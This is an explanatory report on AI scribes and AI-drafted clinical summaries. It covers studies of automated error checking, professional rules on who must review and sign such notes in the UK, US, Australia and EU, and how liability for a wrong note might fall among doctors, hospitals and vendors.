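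Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS hospital trust in London, also rated summaries and were mostly positive. One complaint about medication doses arose because the model had not received the information the clinician expected. A second model with the same data couldn't have noticed the gap, but the clinician could because she knew what should have been there.

The researchers work for Careology, the company behind the app. After the evaluation, they changed the instructions and displayed the source data with each summary. They had tested these changes internally, but clinicians had not yet tested them. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether seeing the source data helps clinicians catch more errors.

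Fox and colleagues tested whether a second model could detect errors that they had put into notes. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs, they removed a fact from one note, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. They had eight versions of a checking model score the notes against the transcript, and counted how often the faulty note scored lower than the correct one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%.

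The eight versions scored 79–94% on added or altered content but only 50–63% on omissions. Fox and colleagues think this is because a model can compare a statement with the transcript but has nothing to compare when asked whether anything is missing. Asking the model several times or rewording the question made little difference.

It helped to change the task so that the model first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first used separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and look for each one in the note, and flagged the note if a critical fact was missing. The second put the whole procedure into a single instruction and gave the model more room to reason.

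| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best version that scored the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best version that answered yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact list in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list in a single instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no version found the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the correct notes, so doctors would probably soon ignore it. The single instruction cost about five cents a note, roughly a tenth of what the separate steps cost when each consultation produced one note. But it gave only a score, so the doctor would have to reread the note to find the problem. The separate steps identified the missing fact, which is more useful than a general warning because a doctor can answer "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" in seconds.

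Both methods usually missed an omission when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. Of 57 notes whose examination section left out a finding that the assessment still referred to, the single instruction flagged four. The separate steps flagged none of 33 in a smaller test. They also flagged only three of 20 false statements, so a hospital would need another check for those.

The checking model did worse on real notes from commercial scribes. With the single instruction, it gave a perfect score to only 55.8% of the notes in which the researchers had confirmed no error, compared with at least 90% of the correct notes in the main test. A hospital would therefore have to reset the threshold for its own notes. Fox and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because their company, Composo, uses this kind of checking model.

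Even if the rates held up in practice, clinicians would still have much of the checking to do. Suppose 15 of every 100 notes have an omission, about the share Fox and colleagues found in commercial scribes. The single instruction would flag about 11 notes, half of them correctly, and miss nine or ten of the 15. A doctor who assumed that unflagged notes were complete would sign those nine or ten without looking for what was missing.

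## What professional rules require of the clinician who signs

If a doctor signs an AI-drafted note that leaves out an allergy, she is professionally responsible for the omission, even though the software made it. Health authorities and regulators in England, Australia and New Zealand take this view, and US rules on signatures lead to much the same result. Most of these rules also call for her to check every draft. They are vaguer about how closely she must read it and whether her hospital must give her time to do so.

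### The person who checks may not be the one to blame

Suppose a consultant uses an AI scribe on a ward round, an intern checks the drafts, and the consultant signs them. One note omits a patient's penicillin allergy. Checking was the intern's job, but a regulator could question both doctors. The GMC's *Good Medical Practice* (2024), which sets the professional standards for British doctors, requires the consultant to be confident that anyone she delegates to has the knowledge, skills and training for the task. The intern must ask for help if he isn't confident that he has them, even after agreeing to do the work.

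Suppose the hospital gave the intern an hour to check 90 notes, or 40 seconds each. The managers who set that schedule would seem to deserve much of the blame. But the GMC regulates doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates, so it can't discipline a manager who is none of these. Whether anyone owes the patient compensation is a separate legal question.

### What a signature asserts

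Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, may refuse to pay for care if nobody has signed the record. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark that signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Noridian, a company that handles Medicare claims, states in *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* that a doctor who signs a note affirms that it adequately documents the care. CMS's 2009 guidance for hospitals is stricter and requires the author of an entry to verify that it is accurate. A note that described the treatment properly but listed the mother's cancer as the patient's own could meet Noridian's standard without meeting the hospital one.

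None of these definitions requires the signer to have written the text. Doctors signed for other people's words long before language models existed, and CMS has rules for several such cases:

- When a human scribe writes the entry, the doctor signs it. The scribe doesn't have to sign, and the record doesn't have to name the scribe.
- When a medical student writes up a visit, the doctor doesn't have to write it up again, but must review the entry and verify it by signing and dating it.
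- When a doctor orders treatment from a preprinted list, she signs the last page and initials any other page on which she selected or changed something. She doesn't have to initial every box she ticks.
- When AI or dictation software transcribes the entry, the doctor has to sign to authenticate it. CMS clarified this in a July 2025 edition of its fact sheet, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*.

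The last rule treats AI as a form of transcription, which fits dictation software better than an ambient scribe. An ambient scribe selects what to include, as a student would, so the rule for students seems the better model for AI drafts. That rule requires more of a doctor than checking for misheard words.

The comparison with students has limits too. A supervisor can ask a student why the note doesn't mention the patient's fall, and watch the student improve over a few weeks. An AI scribe can't explain its reasons in the same way, and an update may change how it writes without the doctor knowing. The GMC's paragraph on delegation is about people, but if it applied to software, a doctor would need to know how accurate her scribe was before using it. Only the hospital or the vendor is likely to have that information.

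CMS also does not let doctors delegate their stamps or electronic authentication codes, so an intern in an American hospital could check the whole team's notes but couldn't sign them as the consultant. The signer must date and time the signature separately from the entry. Those times could show that a doctor signed ten notes in a minute, but not how well she read them.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* recommends ending an AI-drafted letter with a statement that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for its contents. Unlike a Medicare signature, this statement is false if nobody has read the letter. The GMC requires doctors to be honest in all their professional communications. If a hospital set its software to add the statement automatically, its doctors would risk making a false statement whenever they were in a hurry.

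### What the rules mean by checking

Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England issued its guidance in April 2026 with input from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. A version for clinicians, which NHS England last edited in May, includes the same duty to check. The Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* advises health workers in New South Wales, Australia. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has been in force since September 2025. The table compares these with the GMC's standards and CMS's hospital guidance.

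| Rule | Who must check | What the check involves | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Whoever uses the scribe | Check the notes every time and correct errors before they enter the record | The organisation reviews the tool's accuracy and makes sure that users check |
| GMC | The doctor | Take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate | Developers and employers stay responsible for their part in creating, testing and updating the tool |
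| Health Professional Councils Authority | The practitioner | Check for accuracy, completeness and hallucinations every time | The practitioner alone is responsible for the record |
| CMS | The author of the entry | Take a specific action to verify that the entry is accurate | The hospital has a method to require this, and prevents later alterations |
| Texas Legislature | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes | Review all records created with AI to the state medical board's standards | Practitioners and institutions safeguard the integrity of records |

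In the Netherlands, where the Erasmus MC clinicians work, Article 454 of Book 7 of the Civil Code requires the care provider to keep a file on the patient's health and treatment. The article doesn't mention signatures or software, so the provider has the same duty whether a doctor types the entry or a model drafts it. In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, holds doctors responsible for their use of AI.

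The most important difference between the rules is whether better software could reduce how much checking is needed. The Australian advice rules this out, saying that practitioners will never reach a point where they can safely leave the record to the AI. The surgeon in Rotterdam, who expected checking to fade after ten or a thousand good drafts, would break this rule. A duty to take reasonable steps is more flexible, since what is reasonable could depend on how often the software makes mistakes. A British doctor using a scribe in the NHS in England has both kinds of duty. She must check every note, but may be able to justify reading some parts more closely than others.

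NHS England wants the clinician to check the note "within a timeframe that allows for meaningful review". This could mean soon after the visit, while she still remembers it, or with enough time to read the note properly.

The guidance is more specific about translation. If a scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. The American physician who assumed that a scribe was accurate in languages the physician didn't speak could not have checked those translations alone.

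Under the Australian advice, practitioners should review the "transcript". This probably means the finished note, because the advice also refers to completeness and hallucinations. A half-hour conversation at 150 words a minute would produce a 4,500-word transcript, which takes about 19 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading it would help practitioners find facts missing from the note, but a dose that the software misheard would be wrong in both the transcript and the note.

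Doctors are responsible for omissions as well as false statements. Medical Protection (2026), which advises and defends doctors, tells them to make sure notes from transcription software don't omit potentially relevant information. This is a demanding standard, since clinicians in one study found only half of the omissions even though they had the source beside them.

The GMC's list of what a record should usually include offers some help with omissions. It covers the patient's concerns, whether anyone addressed them, and decisions to take no action. A doctor who checked the scribe's headache draft against this list would have a good chance of noticing that the draft left out the patient's fear of a brain tumour. The GMC also forbids doctors to present opinion as established fact, which is roughly what the scribe did when it recorded a cancer patient's belief that his doctors had misdiagnosed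 him.

### A Texas law that may not cover ordinary scribes

The Texas law is narrower than the Houston researchers' description, which suggested that health workers must review AI-generated records in general. The law allows practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes", including treatment recommendations, if they review all records created with AI. They must also tell patients about this use. The bill that the Texas Legislature first considered covered "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to check the information before it entered the record. The final text omits "or other" and that requirement.

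The law may therefore not cover a scribe that only writes up a conversation, but it probably covers one that proposes a diagnosis. It could also be read more broadly, since a doctor who uses even one diagnostic tool has to review "all records created with artificial intelligence", which could include her scribe's notes.

The law leaves the standard of review to the state's medical board. The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* requires a complete and contemporaneous account of each visit. Any examination findings that a template fills in must be current and accurate. Two commercial scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, which is the kind of entry this standard prohibits.

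A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000, and a knowing or intentional one up to $25,000. After three violations, the relevant agency can suspend or revoke a practitioner's licence. These penalties apply to violations of any part of the law, including its rules on where institutions store records, so they don't show that Texas singled out careless checking.

### What the hospital and the vendor have to do

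Before any clinician in England opens a draft, NHS England requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, list the ways the product could harm patients and set out how it will control those risks. The supplier needs its own safety documents, whether or not the product counts as a medical device. Once the scribe is in use, the organisation has to train staff and audit the notes. It should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England also names automation bias as a risk to reduce, so a hospital can't rely on the clinician's check alone to catch the software's mistakes.

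These duties may be weaker in practice than they look. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's national registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Each hospital has to judge the evidence for itself, and a small one may have no one with the skills to do it.

Under data protection law, an organisation such as a hospital is normally the "controller" of the information it holds, which means that it decides why and how to use it. A controller must keep personal data accurate and up to date, so the hospital has a duty to keep records accurate in addition to the clinician's.

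The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* divides responsibility in a similar way. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI, while the people who create, test and update the tools stay responsible for that work after doctors start using them. Under this division, the doctor whose commercial scribe used templates that repeatedly left out the diagnosis has to add it to her note, but the vendor is responsible for the template. But the GMC has little power to hold vendors to this, because it doesn't regulate them or approve technology.

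Correcting the draft is only part of a doctor's duty. The GMC also requires her to report incidents in which software puts patients at risk, and to raise a concern if her employer's systems are unsafe. These reports give the hospital information it can't get from a corrected note, which may look as if the scribe made no mistakes.

NHS England's guidance allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off a summary as accurate. Deleting them makes poor checking harder to detect because it removes the evidence. The guidance also allows the organisation to keep them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital that kept a random sample could find out what its clinicians miss.

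### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets detailed human-oversight requirements only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients by urgency but not drafting clinical notes or summaries. A system can also be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale.

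Whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. An AI scribe that turns a conversation into a note for the doctor to edit usually has an administrative purpose. If the vendor adds a feature that suggests diagnoses or doses, the software may become a medical device. European device rules generally require independent assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the feature could also make the software high-risk under the AI Act. Chart summaries are harder to classify, because highlighting "possible heart failure" is close to suggesting a diagnosis.

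The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the software. The hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Today, a doctor in Rotterdam checks a summary because of record-keeping law and professional standards, and for many AI scribes that will still be true after 2028.

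### Should the person who signs answer for the text?

One reason to hold clinicians responsible for the notes they sign is that other people rely on their signatures. A pharmacist wasn't at the consultation and can't judge whether the dose is what the doctor intended, so he relies on her signature as assurance that it is. If she could later say that the software wrote the note and she had only signed it, her signature wouldn't give him that assurance. Two other reasons are that she was usually in the room, so she can catch mistakes that nobody else can, and that she gets at least some of the time the AI scribe saves.

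The objection is that people are responsible only for what they can control. A doctor can change any word of a draft, but she has little real control if she has 40 seconds to read it, and even less if it describes events from before she met the patient. Holding her fully responsible under these conditions would let the hospital keep the savings while she takes the blame for the mistakes.

The clinician doesn't have to sign. She could write the note herself, or refuse to use the scribe and report that the schedule is unsafe. The GMC expects her to speak up. But writing 26 notes from scratch may take her whole evening, and an intern may not feel able to refuse a consultant. Because she can decline, she bears some responsibility for signing, but she isn't the only one at fault.

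Answering for a mistake is different from being to blame for it. A doctor who signed a note with the wrong dose should correct it, tell the patient and explain what happened, whether or not she could have noticed the error. Someone has to do these things, and the signature shows who. Blame should depend on what she could reasonably have done. She deserves a good deal of it if she signed without reading the note. If she read it carefully and missed one wrong but plausible drug name among many, she deserves little, and the "reasonable steps" standard appears to allow for that.

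Hospitals can also give reviewers more control, which is a better answer to the objection than reducing their responsibility. They can teach reviewers which mistakes their scribe tends to make. They could also let doctors have a faulty template changed, or stop using the product in a clinic where it performs badly. Giving reviewers enough time is harder. A two-minute check for each of 26 patients takes 52 minutes a day, which a hospital would have to subtract from the time it expects the scribe to save.

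The rules don't clearly require anyone to provide those 52 minutes. NHS England tells clinicians to allow for a meaningful review, but in its guidance for organisations it suggests policies, training and audits to make sure users check the output. A hospital could do all of this and still book patients too close together. The Australian advice that "you, and only you" are responsible for your records is harder to defend on this point, because it gives the hospital no responsibility even when the hospital sets the schedule.

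Even with enough time, training and authority, a doctor sees only the drafts she checks. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for missing a gradual decline in their quality that only the hospital could see across thousands of notes.

### Summaries that nobody signs

Most of these rules, including NHS England's scribe guidance, cover what goes into the record. They may not apply to a doctor who reads a chart summary that lists no allergy, prescribes penicillin and never signs the summary.

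She is still responsible for the prescription, because the GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI, whether or not they keep the text. It is harder to say whether she had a duty to check the summary first. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) answers this more directly than the scribe rules do. Doctors there should check AI output, as far as is reasonably practicable, before they use it for patient care or include it in a record. The duty therefore applies once a doctor relies on the text, whether or not she signs it.

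A sensible interpretation of "reasonably practicable" is that the clinician should check the facts on which her decision depends. It can't mean reading the whole record, because the summary would then have no purpose. Before she prescribes penicillin, for example, she should open the allergy list, which takes seconds, but she could leave the date of an old knee operation unchecked. This approach fails when she doesn't know that a fact matters, for example if the summary omits a rare condition that makes an ordinary drug dangerous.

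If the system doesn't keep the summary, nobody can establish later whether the summary left out the allergy or the doctor overlooked it. CMS addresses a similar problem with printouts such as heart tracings, which may show when the test took place but not when a doctor looked at the results. The doctor can sign the printout or mention in another signed document that she reviewed it. A hospital could do the same with chart summaries by saving each one and having the doctor record that she used it.

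However, the next model also reads every saved summary, and Liu and colleagues found that AI summaries in the record made later ones worse. A hospital could avoid this by storing the summaries in a separate log, open to investigators but not to the software that writes the next summary.

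## Who is liable when a wrong summary harms a patient

If a wrong AI summary injures a patient in the US, the patient's strongest claims are usually against the doctors who signed it or relied on it, and against the hospital that employs them. The company that made the software is harder to hold liable. A revised EU directive makes such companies liable to patients for defective software, but only for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. No court is publicly known to have decided such a case, so any prediction has to rely on general legal rules.

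### A blood thinner the patient had stopped

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and cause a stroke. Her cardiologist prescribed apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent clots. At a visit about knee pain, she tells her family doctor that she stopped taking apixaban a month ago because of nosebleeds. He tells her to discuss it with the cardiologist, whom she will see the following week. The ambient scribe's draft lists her as "on apixaban", and the family doctor signs it.

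The cardiologist reads the note and assumes she is still taking the drug. He doesn't ask, and she doesn't mention it because she thinks the family doctor has told him. Three weeks later she has a stroke that takes away her speech and the use of her right arm. Her losses come to $2 million.

To win a malpractice claim, she has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Duty and damage are easy to prove here, since both doctors were treating her and a stroke is a serious injury. If she had mentioned the nosebleeds to the cardiologist and restarted the drug in time to prevent the stroke, she would have had no claim, even though the note was wrong.

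### What a careful reviewer would have caught

The family doctor can't defend himself by saying the software wrote the note. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, explains that failing to document relevant information accurately may be a breach, and that using an AI scribe doesn't change who is responsible. But even though he signed the note, he is liable only if the patient shows that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error.

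She has a good argument. The family doctor heard her say she had stopped the drug, and medications and negation are both on Haimovich and Fazel's list of things to verify. His lawyer could answer that physicians missed most of the planted errors in the experiment with AI-drafted messages, so missing one is weak evidence of carelessness. Her lawyer could reply that the doctor had his memory of the conversation to help him, and that a habit can be careless even when most of a profession shares it.

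The clinician's liability would probably depend on how he reviewed the draft. If the record system shows that he signed the note six seconds after opening it, he will struggle to defend himself. If he read it straight after the visit and corrected two other lines but missed this error, he has a reasonable defence.

He might also be negligent for a reason unrelated to AI. An expert witness could say that he should have phoned the cardiologist himself instead of leaving it to the patient.

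### Whether the cardiologist should have asked

Doctors have to rely on each other's notes, because they can't repeat every conversation a colleague has had. But the cardiologist was responsible for the blood thinner, and the patient was sitting in front of him. It would have taken five seconds to ask whether she was still taking it, and patients often stop a drug without telling the doctor who prescribed it. An expert could easily say that he should have asked. An emergency doctor who had only the note to go on, because she was unconscious, would have a much better defence.

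The cardiologist's mistake probably wouldn't excuse the family doctor. Under US law, a later mistake generally relieves the earlier person of liability only if it was unforeseeable, and one purpose of a note is to let the next doctor rely on it. A jury would more likely divide the blame. Suppose it awarded the patient $2 million and assigned 60% of the blame to the cardiologist and 40% to the family doctor. In some states, the cardiologist would owe $1.2 million and the family doctor $800,000. In others, the patient could collect the full $2 million from either doctor, who would then have to recover the other's share.

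### Proving that the note caused the stroke

The patient must normally show that she would more likely than not have avoided the stroke if the note had been correct. Suppose apixaban prevents two in three strokes in patients like her. If a correct note would certainly have led her to restart it, the chance that she would have avoided the stroke is 67%, which is enough.

But she stopped because of nosebleeds, and might have refused to start again. If there was a 70% chance that the cardiologist would have persuaded her, the figure falls to 0.67 × 0.7, or about 47%. She could then lose the case even though everyone agrees the note was wrong. Some states let a patient claim for the lost chance instead, which here might be worth about $930,000.

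Causation is easier to show when a wrong note leads directly to a harmful act. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* mentions courts that found causation after poor documentation led to unnecessary or wrong-site surgery.

She also has to prove what she told the family doctor. She lost her speech in the stroke, and the signed note contradicts her. The scribe's recording would be the best evidence, but she may not be able to get it. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (Henry) describes *Raphael v. Mantei*, in which a patient in Washington state asked for the recording of a telehealth visit. On 7 August 2026, a trial judge ruled that the state's health records law didn't entitle her to the recording because it served an "administrative purpose", which was to help the doctor write the note.

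The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, and it concerned a patient's right to her records. A patient who sues for malpractice can also ask the court to order disclosure, which is a separate question. The American Medical Association and two Washington associations supported the clinic in *Raphael* and argued that drafts and recordings should be protected in lawsuits too. That protection could hurt some doctors. For example, a recording that showed the patient mumbled the word "off" would help the family doctor more than anyone.

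### The hospital's liability

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If both doctors are employees, the hospital or its insurer will probably pay most or all of the $2 million. But many American doctors are independent contractors, and the patient may then need to show that the hospital itself was careless.

She could look at how it chose and introduced the scribe. Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommend that hospitals approve products centrally, train staff again after updates, set deadlines so that doctors review notes while they remember the visit, and prompt doctors to confirm medications, doses and allergies. This advice isn't a legal standard, but an expert witness could use similar advice to describe what a careful hospital does. A prompt asking the family doctor to confirm the apixaban might well have prevented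 the error.

The case against the hospital would be much stronger if it had known about the problem. Suppose three doctors had already reported that the scribe turned "off" into "on", and nobody had warned the other doctors or contacted the vendor. The hospital would then have known something the family doctor didn't. It would also have trouble defending its choice of scribe if it had given accuracy as little weight as Ontario did.

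Workload is harder to use in court. A schedule that leaves 40 seconds for each note seems careless, but the patient still has to show that the family doctor would have noticed the error given two minutes. The doctor could testify that he would have, but he would be admitting that he signed a note he hadn't read properly.

### The vendor's liability in the US

The patient could sue the vendor for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care in designing or testing the scribe, or in warning its users. She could also bring a product liability claim. Under strict liability, she would have to prove that a defect in the product caused her injury, but not that the vendor was careless. But US courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

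The vendor's best defence is that it sold a tool for writing drafts, told doctors to check them, and had no way to know what the patient meant. But vendors can foresee that doctors will miss errors, which weakens this defence. An AI scribe that highlighted every change in medication would be safer than one that presented every sentence the same way, and a jury might think the vendor should have built it that way.

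Contracts can decide who pays in the end. Software contracts often make the customer responsible for reviewing the output and cap the vendor's liability. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for an AI scribe, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the hospital pays a patient $2 million, it can recover at most 7.5% of that from the vendor.

An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can move even more of the cost. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor for claims about notes that nobody reviewed properly, the patient could win against the vendor and the hospital would pay. The patient didn't sign the contract, so it normally can't stop her from suing over her injury. But the vendor can show the jury the review clause as evidence that it warned its users.

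### The vendor's liability under the EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer was not careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as an American scribe company would be, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

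| Question about the vendor | US law, in general | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI scribe a product? | Courts disagree about software | Yes, including when the vendor supplies it as an online service |
| Must the patient prove carelessness? | Yes for negligence, no for strict product liability | No |
| Who has to prove the defect and its effect? | The patient | The patient, but a court must presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that it is likely |
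| Does the doctor's mistake reduce what the vendor owes her? | It can, depending on the state | No |
| Can the vendor's contract with the hospital limit what it owes her? | Usually not | No |

If the scribe was defective, the patient could therefore claim all her losses from the vendor, even though two doctors could have prevented the stroke. The vendor could ask the court to reduce the amount only if she was partly at fault, for example because she didn't tell the cardiologist that she had stopped the drug.

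It is hard to say whether one wrong line makes a scribe defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A vendor would say that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect draft, and that it told doctors to check. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes mistakes people make through lack of concentration. Its example is a machine operator, but a doctor on her 26th note of the day seems similar.

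A court would still have to decide how many errors are too many. A scribe that reversed a statement about a drug once in 10,000 notes might be safer than the doctor's own typing, while one that did so once in 50 probably wouldn't be. The directive also lets a vendor escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That defence looks weak here, because researchers have already published many examples of scribes reversing the meaning of a statement by dropping a small word.

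A vendor could also argue that the note is information and that its content caused the patient's injury. The European Union states in the directive's introduction that information isn't a product, so the rules don't cover the content of files such as e-books. The patient could answer that her complaint is about the software that produced the false statement, and that companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers under the same passage. Her argument seems better, since the vendor's would leave most of the harm that text-generating AI can do outside the rules, but courts haven't settled the point.

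A patient can claim under the directive even though the hospital bought the software, because the directive covers death and personal injury to any person. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says that software sold only to businesses is largely outside the directive. That is right about the businesses' own losses, but it could mislead a scribe vendor about claims from patients.

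A hospital can also become a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a scribe for its own use or puts its name on someone else's product. It would then be liable for the scribe's defects in the same way as a vendor.

The directive doesn't replace malpractice law, so the patient could still sue the doctors and the hospital under her country's own rules. It prohibits contracts that limit what the vendor owes the injured person, but leaves in place national rules on recovering money from others. A vendor that paid the patient might therefore be able to use an indemnity to pass the cost to the hospital.

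Patients in the EU may find it easier to get evidence than the patient in Washington did. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. Germany's new law goes further and lets courts order disclosure from suppliers and others who aren't being sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). That could include the company whose language model the scribe runs on.

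### When and where the EU rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The start date was 10 December until a correction published in May 2026 made it a day earlier. A scribe already on the market before then stays under the old rules, which don't mention software. However, if the vendor substantially modifies it through an update on or after that date, the directive treats the updated version as newly placed on the market.

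People generally cannot sue a private company under a directive until their country has put it into national law. At least four of the 27 member states had done so by early December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in late summer, and Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number and date of the Lithuanian act.

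Other countries may have passed their laws since then. The Dutch bill was in parliament in the summer, and Reed Smith expected it to pass in the autumn. Ireland had not even published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, though the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law, even if her hospital bought its AI scribe in 2027.

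Great Britain isn't bound by the directive. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in October 2026 treating software and AI as products there too. Its final report is due in late 2027. Northern Ireland must follow the EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland reported no significant progress there as of September.

### What patients have sued over so far

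Most of the known lawsuits over AI scribes are about recording. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He says a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his appointment without the consent California law requires. KPBS (2025) reports that he found out when he read his visit notes, which said he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

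If Saucedo is right, his note contained a false statement that a doctor signed. But he is suing over his privacy, and the KPBS report doesn't mention any harm to his health. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with similar claims about recording and false statements of consent.

Patients filed another proposed class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, TechTarget reported. Patients suing Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania have a different complaint. They knew about the AI tool but say nobody told them that their conversations would go to Abridge, or that the company could keep them for commercial purposes, according to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*.

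How a vendor uses recordings may decide some of these cases. In August 2026, a federal court in California let wiretapping claims proceed against Otter.ai, which makes a notetaker for online meetings. The court treated Otter as an eavesdropper because the company allegedly used the recordings to improve its models, according to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*. The case didn't involve a clinical scribe, and the court didn't find that Otter had broken the law.

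None of these suits would help the woman with the stroke. The EU directive wouldn't help Saucedo, because it doesn't compensate people for a loss of privacy alone.

Healthcare Dive reports that there are no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer it interviewed, warns that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice claims move slowly through the courts, and many end in private settlements. A patient may also struggle to find out that AI wrote the sentence that harmed her. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that wrong notes do little harm.

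### What malpractice insurers tell doctors

Organisations that insure or defend doctors say that whoever signs a summary is responsible for it. Writing for MDDUS, a British mutual that indemnifies doctors, Nazem (2026) says in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that if an AI-assisted discharge summary is wrong or incomplete, the clinician whose name is on the record will be accountable. Medical Protection's advice on omissions is consistent with this.

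The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that as doctors get used to AI scribes, they may put less effort into reviewing notes, sign them without thinking critically, or assume that the software captured everything important, according to Healthcare Dive. The insurer has a financial reason to give this warning, because it pays when a careless review leads to a claim.

These warnings don't show whether insurers would refuse to pay for an error in an AI note. That depends on the policy, so a doctor should ask her insurer before using an AI scribe her hospital hasn't approved.

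Nazem doesn't think the current position is fair. He wants clearer national guidance, better training and stronger regulation, and argues that AI shouldn't "transfer new risks onto the doctors expected to use it". MDDUS would benefit financially if hospitals and vendors paid a larger share.

### The clinician as crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

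Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They were writing about AI that recommends decisions, and argued that it can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the software while leaving her liable for the result, even though she may not understand how the software reached its recommendation.

This criticism only partly applies to the blood-thinner case, because the family doctor had heard the patient himself and could correct one word without understanding the model. It applies more strongly to a doctor who signs an AI discharge summary covering five days when someone else was in charge. She faces what Atiku and colleagues call oversight asymmetry, and a court would treat her unfairly if it compared her with a reviewer who knew the patient and had plenty of time.

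"Liability sink" can also mislead about money, because the hospital or an insurer usually pays the patient and the doctor rarely pays the full cost herself. She still has to go through the lawsuit. In the US, an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on her behalf must also report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before they let her practise. A vendor whose contract caps its losses at a year's fees faces nothing similar.

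The main reply is that patients need one person who is answerable. Without one, the woman with the stroke, who cannot speak, might have to work out who is responsible while the vendor blames the family doctor for not checking, the family doctor blames the hospital's schedule, and the hospital blames the cardiologist for not asking.

This is a good argument for giving the patient one party to claim from, but that party could be the hospital. It has more money than a doctor, and it chose the scribe and set the schedule. It could pay the patient in full and then recover part of the cost from the vendor. Doctors might check less carefully if they knew the hospital would pay, but the difference might be small, because hospitals already pay for their employees' mistakes and doctors would still answer to their regulators.

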